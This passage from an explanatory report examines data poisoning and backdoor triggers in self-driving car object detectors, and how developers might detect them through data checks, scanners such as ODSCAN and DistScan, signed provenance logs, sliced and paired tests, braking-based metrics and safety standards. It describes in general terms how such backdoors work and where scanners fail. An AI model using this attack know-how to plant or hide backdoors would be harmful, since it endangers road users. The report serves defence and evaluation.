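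Deliberately deleted boxes might be easier to find than these errors. Many of the objects left unlabeled in KITTI are tiny, but an attacker who wants a car to miss people close to it has to delete the boxes of people who are clearly visible. A detector trained on clean data should detect those people with high confidence. The developer could then check whether the flagged people have something in common, such as an umbrella or a rainy night. The benchmark contains no planted errors, so it doesn't test whether deliberate deletions are easier to find.

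Slightly shrunken boxes are harder to find. MetaDetect treats a detection as a possible error only if its IoU with the label is below 0.5, and ShrinkBox labels stay above that threshold for any car more than about 12 metres away. ObjectLab also has a score for badly placed boxes, so it is more likely to find them.

Automatically discarding examples the model fits badly is riskier than ranking them for a person to review, because it may remove correctly labeled ones, as it did in Jagielski and colleagues' experiment.

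None of these tools is designed to find a clean-label attack. The developer would have to search the recordings for unusual patterns that keep appearing next to objects of the same class. A simple search for near-duplicates might find the copied laser points in the Mirage experiment, but a real object on the cars wouldn't leave any.

### Does augmentation clean the data?

Developers often enlarge a dataset through augmentation, adding altered or synthetic versions of its examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new examples that resemble the originals. Some researchers have suggested that using a GAN could clean poisoned data, because it should reproduce common features and leave out rare ones.

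In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, presented in July 2026, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested the idea and got the opposite result. They used two-class classifiers and ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D objects. To poison one class, they randomly deleted half the points from up to 40% of its 1,500 training objects. They trained one classifier on these objects and another on objects generated by a GAN trained on them.

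At the 40% rate, augmentation raised the attack's success from 5.8% to 17.6%, apparently because the GAN had learned to produce damaged objects. Lazrag and colleagues define success as the increase in missed objects divided by the whole test set, but only 300 of the 600 test objects belonged to the poisoned class. Among those 300, the extra misses amount to about 12% without augmentation and 35% with it.

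The experiment was very different from training a driving detector. ModelNet contains single objects instead of road scenes, and the classifier didn't have to draw boxes. The attack also used no trigger, so the study shows that general damage can survive augmentation but doesn't show that a backdoor can. Chan and colleagues provide better evidence about backdoors, though with simpler augmentation. They randomly flipped images while training their BadDet detectors, and the backdoors still worked. Augmentation may be useful for other reasons, but it doesn't replace checking the data.

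### Detector Cleanse

Once the detector is trained, a developer can test how it reacts to suspicious images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that many defences designed for image classifiers work worse or fail on detectors. When Chan and colleagues adapted one called STRIP and allowed it a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed at least 30% of the poisoned images. They therefore proposed Detector Cleanse, which examines one image at a time:

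1. Cut 100 objects out of clean images.
2. Run the detector on the image under test.
3. Blend each of the 100 objects into the area of a predicted box, to get 100 altered versions.
4. Measure how undecided the detector is about the class in each version, and take the average.
5. Repeat this for every box, and flag the image if any average is unusually low or high.

The measure in the fourth step is entropy. If the detector gives class *c* a probability of $p_c$, then

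$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while three equal probabilities give 1.10. Blending a dog or a bicycle into an ordinary person's box should raise the entropy by making the prediction less certain. But if a trigger makes the detector report a person, the detector may keep doing so whatever is blended in, so the entropy stays low. A trigger that hides a person raises the entropy, because it lowers the probability of the correct class and leaves no class with a high probability.

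Chan and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images for each attack, using Faster R-CNN. At the middle of three settings, it correctly classified 91.0% of images as clean or poisoned when the attack invented objects, 88.6% when it changed the class of single objects, 87.3% when it made objects vanish and 82.6% when it changed the class of every object. For vanished objects, they report that Detector Cleanse missed 7.7% of poisoned images and raised false alarms on 5.0% of clean ones.

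These three figures for vanished objects add up to 100%. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, that should happen only if both error rates were calculated as shares of all 1,000 images. The real rates would then be twice as high, with about 15% of poisoned images missed and 10% of clean ones flagged. Even if only 5% of clean images were flagged, a car that processes ten frames a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. The method also has to test 100 versions of every box. It therefore seems better suited to recorded drives than to a moving car, though recorded drives reveal a backdoor only if they contain its trigger.

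*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) objects that Detector Cleanse assumes full knowledge of the attack, and proposes TRACE, which needs only the detector's output. TRACE changes the background around an object and measures how much the confidence score varies. Dunnett and colleagues explain that the score varies unusually little for an object with a trigger, because it depends more on the trigger than on the scene.

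Flagging an image still leaves the self-driving car without a reliable detection. *ODPure* is therefore meant to clean the image so that the car can use it. Cleaning an image is harder for a detector than for a classifier, because a change that disrupts the trigger on one car may also make the detector worse at finding nearby cars.

### Searching a detector for hidden triggers

A scanner can look for a backdoor without a picture of the trigger. It puts a patch on some of the objects in a few clean images, then adjusts the patch step by step until the finished detector makes a specific mistake. If one small patch causes the same mistake on many objects, the detector may have a backdoor. Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) both work roughly this way. They need the detector's weights, which a company may not have for a model it buys.

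A scanner can easily flag a clean detector as poisoned, because patches that fool a model also exist for models nobody has poisoned, as Tao and colleagues found with image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme on backdoors, explains how the scanner ODSCAN tries to distinguish poisoned detectors from clean ones. It checks how often the patch works across images and the confidence of individual boxes. To save time, it first picks out the few pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to involve, such as cars mislabelled as pedestrians. A scan takes a few hundred seconds.

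The programme tested ODSCAN on 594 detectors, of which 304 were clean and 290 had backdoors. ODSCAN classified 94% of them correctly on average, compared with 61% for the other methods. Calling every detector clean would have been correct 51% of the time. The 94% combines missed backdoors and false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often ODSCAN would flag a clean detector.

ODSCAN has done much worse on newer attacks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested it on backdoors that affect a whole scene instead of one object, and its accuracy was 50% in every configuration, no better than chance. The paper's own scanner, DistScan, looks for a shift in the distribution of the detector's raw boxes before the software removes duplicates. Its accuracy averaged 96.3% both for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and for YOLOv5 on COCO.

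The same researchers then added 360 detectors, including some with three of the BadDet attacks. They measured how often a scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned detector a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DistScan reached 0.87 and ODSCAN 0.58. DistScan's accuracy had been near-perfect before, which suggests that its performance, too, depends on the kind of attack, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

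*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives one reason scanners fail. Django and ODSCAN are built on the assumption that the attacker targets a single class of object, such as cars. Several attacks, including BadDet+ and the clean-label attack by Cheng and colleagues, can affect objects of any class. This gap is serious because a scanner may be the only one of these checks that could detect an attack that alters the training software and leaves the dataset looking normal.

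Scanners that search for small patches also have little chance of finding a backdoor triggered by night or rain. The TrojAI report justifies searching for patches on the grounds that other triggers are hard to use physically, since the attacker would have to change the entire scene, but night and rain change it without the attacker's involvement. These scanners may also miss ShrinkBox, because they look for objects that appear, vanish or change class. The results above come from camera images, so they give little guidance on LiDAR triggers.

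Even if a developer finds a backdoor, a little extra training may not remove it. Dunnett and colleagues took detectors with BadDet+ backdoors and retrained them on 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images, about 2% or 4% of the training set. In most of these tests, the trigger still hid more than 40% of the signs from the detector. Retraining from scratch on checked data is safer, but only if the developer knows which data to leave out.

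### What would signed records prove?

The developer needs provenance records to trace where each recording and label came from and who changed it. A useful entry lists the frame, the old and new labels, the account that made the change, the time, and the version of the labelling instructions. The account holder signs the entry with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

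To stop someone from quietly rewriting old entries, the software can link them. It computes a checksum *h* for each entry that also covers the checksum before it:

$$h_i = \text{checksum}(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If somebody edits entry 500 in the log, its checksum changes, and so does every later one. The developer should store a copy of the latest checksum outside the labelling system, because an administrator who controls the whole log could otherwise recompute the checksums. The training software also has to reject any file that doesn't match the log, or an attacker could bypass the log.

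In the night-rain example, a complete log would show whether one account deleted the 161 boxes in an afternoon or 40 annotators left them out over several months. It would also show which detectors were trained on the altered labels. If the boxes were there when a reviewer approved the frames, the developer could restore them without relabelling the frames.

A signature proves that someone used a particular key. It doesn't prove that the key's owner made the change or meant harm, or that a label is correct. An annotator who follows a bad instruction still leaves a valid record, although the instruction's version number may help trace the error.

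The log also doesn't cover anything that happened before its first entry, so it would show nothing wrong if a test vehicle recorded a car carrying a planted object. A record of the data wouldn't reveal a tampered training program either, so the developer needs to log the training code and the starting model too. Another team could then use these records to train the detector again on separate computers. Random choices in training would make the two detectors slightly different, but if only the original missed people with red umbrellas, the developer would have a reason to inspect the machines that produced it.

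## Which tests would expose these failures?

Checking the data and scanning the model can't rule out a planted fault, so a developer also has to test how the detector behaves. Better tests can correct for wrong labels, groups with very few examples, and scores that don't account for danger, but they can't reveal a failure in a situation that never comes up during testing.

### A test set from somebody else

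If an attacker may have corrupted the developer's labels, another organisation should record and label the test set. That organisation needs its own cars, annotators and written labelling rules. It also needs to record on different streets from the developer, and it should keep the labels secret. An attacker in the developer's supply chain then can't make the test labels match the corrupted training labels.

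Testing against correct, independent labels would have lowered the mAP of the detector poisoned with ShrinkBox. Its mAP stayed high because Shahzad and colleagues had also shrunk the boxes in the test labels. Relabelling KITTI also sharply lowered most detectors' scores, although nobody had poisoned that dataset.

A difference in labelling rules can also cause a large drop in score. If the outside annotators draw boxes around people sitting at café tables and the developer's annotators don't, even a detector without faults will lose points. The tester can check for this by running several developers' detectors on the same test set. If only one does badly, the labelling rules are unlikely to be the cause.

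Secrecy also matters. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates car safety, buys cars on the open market and tests them itself, but it publishes its procedures in advance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to the standard dummies but not to pedestrians who dress or look different. Abrecht and colleagues note that even when the test set is hidden, developers learn something about the data each time they get a score, which can make later scores unreliable. The tester should therefore limit attempts and regularly replace some of the scenes.

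### How many cases are enough?

Splitting test results into slices, such as pedestrians at night in rain, can reveal a failure that the average hides. This would have exposed the most damaging of Jagielski and colleagues' subpopulation attacks on image classifiers, which hardly changed accuracy outside the targeted group.

Scores on small slices of the test data are unreliable. *WorkIng* (2026), which introduces a dataset of highway work zones, leaves pedestrians, buses and motorcycles out of its night-time results because there are too few labels for a reliable average precision (AP). This avoids a misleading number but leaves readers with no information about pedestrians at night. Publishing the count with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result, would be more useful. The table shows the 95% interval for a detector that finds 80% of the pedestrians in a slice.

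| Pedestrians found | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

A minimum count of 100 would be enough to notice a collapse from 80% to 40%, but not a decline from 80% to 75%.

Sometimes a detector passes every case in a slice. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

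$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If there is one failure, the developer needs about 474 cases for the same confidence. Even a 1% rate could be too high, because a fleet that meets 10,000 such pedestrians a year might miss 100 of them.

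Test cases have to be independent. A camera that records ten frames per second produces 300 frames of one woman in 30 seconds, but she is still one case. Missing her in one frame does little harm, so a better definition of failure would be that the car didn't detect her in time to brake.

A developer needs far fewer test cases to notice a severe failure than to rule out a rare one. If a backdoor makes the detector miss half of all pedestrians with red umbrellas, testing five such pedestrians gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one miss. If the detector also misses some ordinary pedestrians, the developer needs more cases to compare the two miss rates.

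Checking many slices produces false alarms. If a developer examines 100 slices and flags any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, they will flag about five slices even if the detector is sound. Retesting the flagged slices on new recordings will remove most of these false alarms.

### Looking for rare cases on purpose

If a condition occurs in 0.1% of scenes, a developer has to sample about 300,000 scenes at random to get 300 examples of it. Targeted collection takes much less work. The developer can send test cars out on rainy nights, search old recordings for wet roads, or stage scenes on a test track. This measures the failure rate within the condition, but not how often the condition occurs.

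Importance sampling combines the two. The developer tests rare cases more often than they occur, then gives each result a weight to correct for this. If a kind of scene makes up a share *p* of real driving and a share *q* of the test, its weight is *p*/*q*. With *f* equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\, f_i$$

Suppose half of 1,000 test scenes show night rain, which makes up 0.1% of real driving. Each night-rain scene has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. If the detector fails in 50 of the night-rain scenes and five of the others, the estimated overall failure rate is (50 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998)/1,000, or about 1.0%. The same test gives a failure rate of 10% in night rain. A random sample of 1,000 scenes would probably contain only one or two night-rain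 scenes.

The overall rate of 1.0% still doesn't show the 10%, so the developer should report both. The weights are also only as accurate as the estimate of how common each condition is. More seriously, the method depends on knowing which cases matter. If nobody thinks of red umbrellas, the test won't include more of them, and even a dangerous condition adds nothing to the estimate if it never appears in the test.

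### Changing one thing at a time

A slice can mislead because its scenes differ from the others in several ways. Night scenes, for example, may come from emptier streets or another city. A paired test avoids this by comparing two versions of the same scene that differ in one way, such as thicker fog, a more reflective jacket or an added object.

Cheng and colleagues' clean-label attack is good evidence for paired tests. Their poisoned YOLOv3 scored almost normally on clean images, but when they added the trigger, it missed most of the objects it had previously detected.

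A simulator can change the pattern on an object while keeping the rest of the scene the same. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test 48 detectors against 23 published attack patterns on vehicles, people and traffic signs. The weather, light, distance and camera angle were the same for every pattern. The study also tested the objects without a pattern and with random noise, to find out whether any strange surface would confuse the detector. These were adversarial patterns, not backdoor triggers, but the same comparisons would work for both. Parsons and Li's Mirage experiment lacked a comparison of this kind.

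The pairs also make small effects easier to detect. Suppose a developer tests 200 pedestrians with and without an umbrella:

| | Found with umbrella | Missed with umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **Found without umbrella** | 170 | 15 |
| **Missed without umbrella** | 1 | 14 |

Recall falls from 92.5% to 85.5% when the same 200 people are shown with the umbrella. The detector misses 15 people it found without the umbrella and finds one it had missed. If the umbrella made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 2,000 tests. A difference this large between two separate groups of 200 people would be weaker evidence, because it would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

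Umbrellas also hide people's faces and shoulders, so the developer should run the same pairs through a detector trained on other data. If that detector gets worse by the same amount, the umbrella probably just makes people harder to see.

The edited scenes have to be realistic. Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't create headlight glare or reflections on a wet road, so a detector could pass that test and still fail at night. Tests with digitally added triggers can also overstate the risk. The BadDet+ trigger hid fewer traffic signs when it was photographed in a real scene than when it was added digitally. A developer can confirm important results on a test track by filming a dummy with and without the object a few minutes apart.

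### Errors in metres and in braking

The error in estimated distance, in metres, is the simplest score tied to harm. It would expose ShrinkBox if the test images contain the trigger. The test also needs to compare the estimates with true distances, taken from a source the attacker hasn't altered, such as a separate laser scan.

A missed object has no predicted distance, so it needs a different measure. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the object. If the object is at distance *R*, the car is approaching it at a constant speed *v*, and the system takes *t* seconds to react, the required deceleration is

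$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) approaches a woman standing in its path, and reacts in 0.3 seconds, the value Kaul and colleagues use. If the detector finds her at 25 metres, the car has to brake at 4.7 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it finds her only at 12 metres, the car has to brake at 12.6 metres per second squared, which is beyond the limit of 10 that they assume for emergency braking.

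One test scores each missed object by the highest deceleration needed while the detector was missing it. It scores each phantom object, one that isn't there, by how much speed the car would lose braking for it. In one example, a phantom stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second.

On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors scored below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. A developer could use the scores to decide which of thousands of errors to examine first. But the calculation uses the recorded speeds. In another of their examples, the detector missed a vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds, and the required deceleration never exceeded 2.4 because the recorded car was slowing down anyway. A car that relied on the faulty detector might not have slowed down. Kaul and colleagues say that their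 scores can't replace tests in which the software drives.

### PKL, a score based on the car's plan

A developer can measure how each error changes the car's planned path instead of choosing in advance which errors are dangerous. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes one such score, planning KL-divergence (PKL).

They first trained a neural network on 1.2 million car trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a car will go, given a map and the objects around the car over the previous two seconds. The network divides the surroundings into 0.3-metre squares and outputs the probability that the car will be in each square at quarter-second intervals, up to about four seconds ahead.

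To score a detector, the software runs this planner twice on each scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. If *p*\* is the probability of square *x* at time *t* with the labelled objects, and *p* is the probability with the detected objects, then

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p^*_t(x)\, \ln\frac{p^*_t(x)}{p_t(x)}$$

A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse. In a simplified case with one moment and two options, suppose the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping for the woman and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses her and those probabilities become 20% and 80%, the PKL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Missing a parked car might lower the probability of stopping only to 88%, for a PKL of about 0.002. Recall would count each as one missed object.

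Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and heading. When they removed five vehicles per scene from otherwise perfect detections, NDS stayed about the same whichever vehicles they removed. PKL rose more when the removed vehicles were close or fast-moving.

They then showed online workers pairs of faulty detections from the same scene, choosing pairs that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite order of danger. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is some evidence that PKL matches common sense, but the workers weren't safety experts, and some of their comments suggested they hadn't understood the task.

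PKL also has weaknesses as a test for planted failures. Its planner assumes that other road users won't react to the car, and the position it rated most likely for the car was off by 1.27 metres on average. The dataset score is an average over scenes, so a severe failure in one rainy night scene can barely change it, as with mAP. And if someone has deleted a pedestrian's label and the poisoned detector misses her, she will be missing from both sets of objects given to the planner, and the detector will receive a perfect score for that scene.

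Reporting PKL separately for each driving condition helps reveal failures that an overall average can hide. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and mAP agreed overall but behaved differently at night, in rain, at junctions and in dense traffic. For one detector, mAP was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, while PKL (higher is worse) rose from 0.13 to 1.35.

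### Do these scores predict crashes better than mAP?

Two groups tested how closely detection scores correlate with collisions in simulation. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues put 16 LiDAR detectors into the same driving system in CARLA. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), Liao, Cheng and colleagues report results from their earlier study, which included a score they had designed. The table gives the absolute correlation between each score and the number or rate of collisions, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

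| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| mAP with more weight on near objects | 0.955 | – |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |

The planner-based score did worse than mAP. It measured the distance in metres between the paths planned with labelled and detected objects. PKL is calculated differently, so the result isn't direct evidence against it. The planner-based score may have done badly because a one-metre change counts the same whether the car brakes early for nothing or fails to brake for a person.

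NDS-USC combines NDS with USC, a score for how safely each predicted box covers the real object. USC multiplies two numbers, each capped at 1. One is the share of the object that the box covers from the self-driving car's viewpoint, and the other is the object's true distance divided by its predicted distance. Suppose a system affected by ShrinkBox places a car at 25 metres instead of 20. The box covers 64% of the car's area in the image and the distance ratio is 20/25, so the score is 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Placing the car at 15 metres would score 1, because the error would only make the system more cautious.

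Neither study settles which score is best. With 16 detectors, the true value behind a measured correlation of about 0.8 could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and Schreier and colleagues used two versions of each of eight designs, which weakens the evidence further. The detectors also varied widely in general quality, so almost any sensible score should correlate with their collisions. A poisoned detector may be as good as a clean one except when the trigger appears, and these correlations don't show which score would reveal the difference.

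Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant experiment in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*. They shifted objects in perfect detections by 0.6 metres, towards the car or away, then let a planner drive with the altered detections in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. Their own score, P-mAP, rejects any box that puts an object's nearest surface more than half a metre too far away.

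| Objects moved | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 m, moved closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Within 20 m, moved farther away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved farther away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

mAP was the same for a harmless error and a dangerous one. P-mAP distinguished them for nearby objects, but it also fell to 25.0 when distant objects moved farther away, which hardly affected the driving. Tanaka and colleagues say that P-mAP "aligns closely" with driving, and for distant objects that is too generous. They also chose a shift just above their half-metre limit, so the score may react much less to a shift of 0.4 metres.

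Liao and colleagues found that a system can score lower on detection and still plan safer paths. They retrained SparseDrive, which learns detection and planning together, to give more weight to the side of each object that faces the car. On nuScenes, the detection score (NDS) fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but the share of planned paths that led to a collision also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%. Both results are averages over ten training runs.

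### The whole car in simulation

In a full simulation, the detector's output goes to the tracker, the planner and the controls, and the car's movements change what its sensors record next. Missing a pedestrian may be harmless if the detector finds her half a second later, or fatal if the car has already accelerated. The simulation can also reveal planning faults like the one that let Waymos drive past stopped school buses.

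Testing a detector by driving it is slow, however. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's ordinary scores, but three days to drive it through 36 routes of roughly 1.5 kilometres each. Those 54 kilometres are far too few to meet rare conditions by chance, so the developer has to add them to the scenes.

Developers can speed up simulation by replacing the detector with a simpler model that imitates its errors. But *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) found that planners behaved differently with substitutes that seemed to imitate a detector equally well. A substitute built from ordinary scenes would also lack any backdoor, because it would never have seen the trigger. To test for poisoning, developers have to run the real detector on realistic sensor data.

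For systems that steer directly from sensor input, errors on recorded data are a poor guide to how well they drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that these errors correlated with driving performance in simulation even less than earlier work had suggested. Giving more weight to moments when the system was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator. This weighting might not help detect a backdoor, because a poisoned model can be confident when it is wrong.

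### Why nobody can test everything

Forty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether someone has an umbrella, produce about 1.1 trillion combinations. Testing ten per second would take roughly 3,500 years. A real trigger could also be any shape, colour or arrangement of laser points, so no list of conditions is complete.

One compromise is to test every pair of settings. Suppose a developer lists ten conditions with four settings each, such as four levels of rain and four kinds of object in a pedestrian's hand. These settings form more than a million complete combinations but only 720 pairs. Each scene covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all. Each pair may appear only once or twice, though, so the developer should repeat the scenes with different people and streets.

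This plan includes night with rain, night with an umbrella, and rain with an umbrella, but not necessarily all three in the same scene. Any three of the conditions have 64 combinations of settings, so 30 scenes cover fewer than half of them and could easily miss a backdoor that needs three conditions.

Automated search uses earlier results to choose the next test. The software might make the rain heavier, lower the sun, and keep any change that makes the detector less confident that a pedestrian is present. This works well for weaknesses that worsen gradually as conditions change, and it can reach combinations of many conditions. It may not find a planted trigger, because a detector can behave normally until the whole trigger is present, with no earlier drop in confidence to guide the search.

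Covering every pair of listed conditions is therefore better for finding sudden failures that depend on one or two of them, while search is better for finding gradual failures. This comparison is based on how the methods work, not on an experiment. Because search picks out the worst scenes, its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary driving. After search finds a weakness, the developer should test a fresh sample of similar scenes to measure how common the failure is.

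A developer can look for unknown triggers by running two detectors, trained on separate data, over many unlabelled driving recordings. The developer can then examine scenes where one detector confidently finds a person and the other finds nothing. Many disagreements will have ordinary causes, and the method can't find a trigger that never appears in the recordings. If an attacker keeps the trigger off the road until the day of the attack, only luck or an inspection of the training data is likely to reveal it.

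The table compares the tests. "Shown" means an experiment measured the effect, though not always in a finished product. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how the test and the failure work.

| Test | ShrinkBox | Planted trigger | Subpopulation attack | Ordinary label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent recordings and labels | Yes, if the trigger appears (inferred) | Yes, if the trigger appears often enough (inferred) | Only if the group is large or scored separately (inferred) | Yes, for new labels on old recordings (shown) |
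| Results by slice | Not if the test labels are shrunken too (shown) | Only with a slice for the trigger (inferred) | Yes, for classifiers (shown); for detectors (inferred) | Yes, if the errors share a condition and the test labels are correct (inferred) |
| Paired scenes | Yes, if the tester adds the trigger and measures box size or distance (inferred) | Yes, with the right trigger (shown) | Yes, if the tester changes the right condition realistically (inferred) | Only for errors linked to the changed condition (inferred) |
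| Error in metres | Yes, with the trigger and true distances (shown) | Only if the trigger shifts or resizes boxes (inferred) | Only if boxes are misplaced, not missing (inferred) | Yes, for misplaced boxes, with true distances (inferred) |
| Missed objects in the braking path, or PKL | PKL may show it if the planner uses the wrong distance (inferred) | Yes, with the trigger and correct labels (inferred) | Yes, if scored separately with correct labels (inferred) | Yes, for errors that affect the car's path, with correct labels (inferred) |
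| Full simulation | Yes, if the trigger appears and the car relies on box size (inferred) | Yes, if the simulated trigger works like the real one (inferred) | Yes, if the simulated condition is realistic (inferred) | Only for errors that change how the car drives (inferred) |

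## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Current rules mostly let the manufacturer choose the tests for its detector and argue that the results show the car is safe. In some countries an authority reviews that argument before the car goes on sale, while in others regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong.

Five documents matter most for a detector's data and tests. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and ISO/SAE 21434 are voluntary standards. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the EU, Japan and elsewhere.

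| Document | Data poisoning | Evidence by condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (performance limits) | Leaves attacks to cybersecurity standards | Yes, for conditions that could cause a hazard | The manufacturer or an assessor it hires |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Covers faults in datasets generally | Yes, for the conditions the AI has to handle | The manufacturer or an assessor it hires |
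| UL 4600 (safety cases) | Belongs in the safety argument if it is a credible hazard | Yes, as support for each claim | An assessor independent of the developers |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) | Possible threat, but training data is not singled out | No | The manufacturer or an assessor it hires |
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | Possible threat, but training data is not singled out | No | A national approval authority or its technical service |

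### Safety standards and rare conditions

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. In its model, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, a "triggering condition", such as an unfamiliar road sign, activates a weakness in the detector. The detector then gives a wrong output, which may make the car behave dangerously. A triggering condition doesn't need an attacker, and night rain would count as one.

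The developer starts from the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as city streets in dry weather. Clause 11 of the standard requires the developer to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring on the road to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks. Monitoring is necessary because of cases like electric scooters. Many datasets contain none, so a detector would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians, although the riders move much faster.

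The developer has to justify how many rainy nights are enough. Abrecht and colleagues also point out that any description of the design domain is coarse, because nobody can list every relevant property of the world. A description might include rain and darkness, but it probably wouldn't include red umbrellas.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of safety engineering to AI. It covers how engineers specify, collect, check and maintain datasets. A developer who followed it carefully would look for missing labels and for conditions with few examples before training.

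UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer might claim that its detector finds pedestrians on rainy nights in time for the car to stop. It would then have to support the claim with reasoning and evidence, including test results for rainy nights. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the detector, so the assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

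### Who is responsible for a poisoned label?

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so poisoning falls to the cybersecurity engineers. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they list what an attacker might want to damage, work out how the attacker could reach it, and rate the risk. But the standard concentrates on systems in or on the vehicle, so the engineers may leave a labelling contractor's server out of their analysis.

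UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cybersecurity during development and production, and for detecting and responding to attacks once its cars are on the road. An authority audits this system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The regulation lists staff abusing their access to servers as a threat, and it requires the manufacturer to manage risks from its suppliers. An authority could therefore ask who can edit the training labels, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

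Security engineers and safety engineers can both easily miss poisoned labels. The security engineers may protect the label files without knowing whether the labels are right, while the safety engineers may assume that nobody has tampered with the detector's data when they test it.

UN experts have begun to address this gap. WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, set up a group on AI after the UK and Germany proposed one in March 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's documents, describes a draft that lists data poisoning, changes in the data over time and insufficient test coverage as risks. A related catalogue matches 23 risks with documents that may help to manage them, including ISO/PAS 8800, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK wanted to add poor management of AI suppliers and a lack of independence between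 a system's developers and those who verify it. The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues suggest that poor supplier management is a real problem in data labelling.

This work is guidance so far, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29 has given the group until June 2027 to submit a formal document. Members disagree about what should follow. The EU's representative wanted to keep the option of drafting requirements. Canada's representative told experts in January 2026 "not to consider regulation mature enough", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*.

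### Does the EU AI Act cover cars?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, including measures to detect it. Article 10 requires the systems' training and test data to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Together, these requirements would cover much of what a developer needs to do about deleted bounding boxes and missing data from rainy nights.

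But these articles don't apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the type-approval laws for motor vehicles, from nearly all of the act's high-risk duties. The European Commission must consider those duties when it writes new type-approval rules for AI systems that are safety components. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 to look for poisoned data, though a future vehicle rule could create one.

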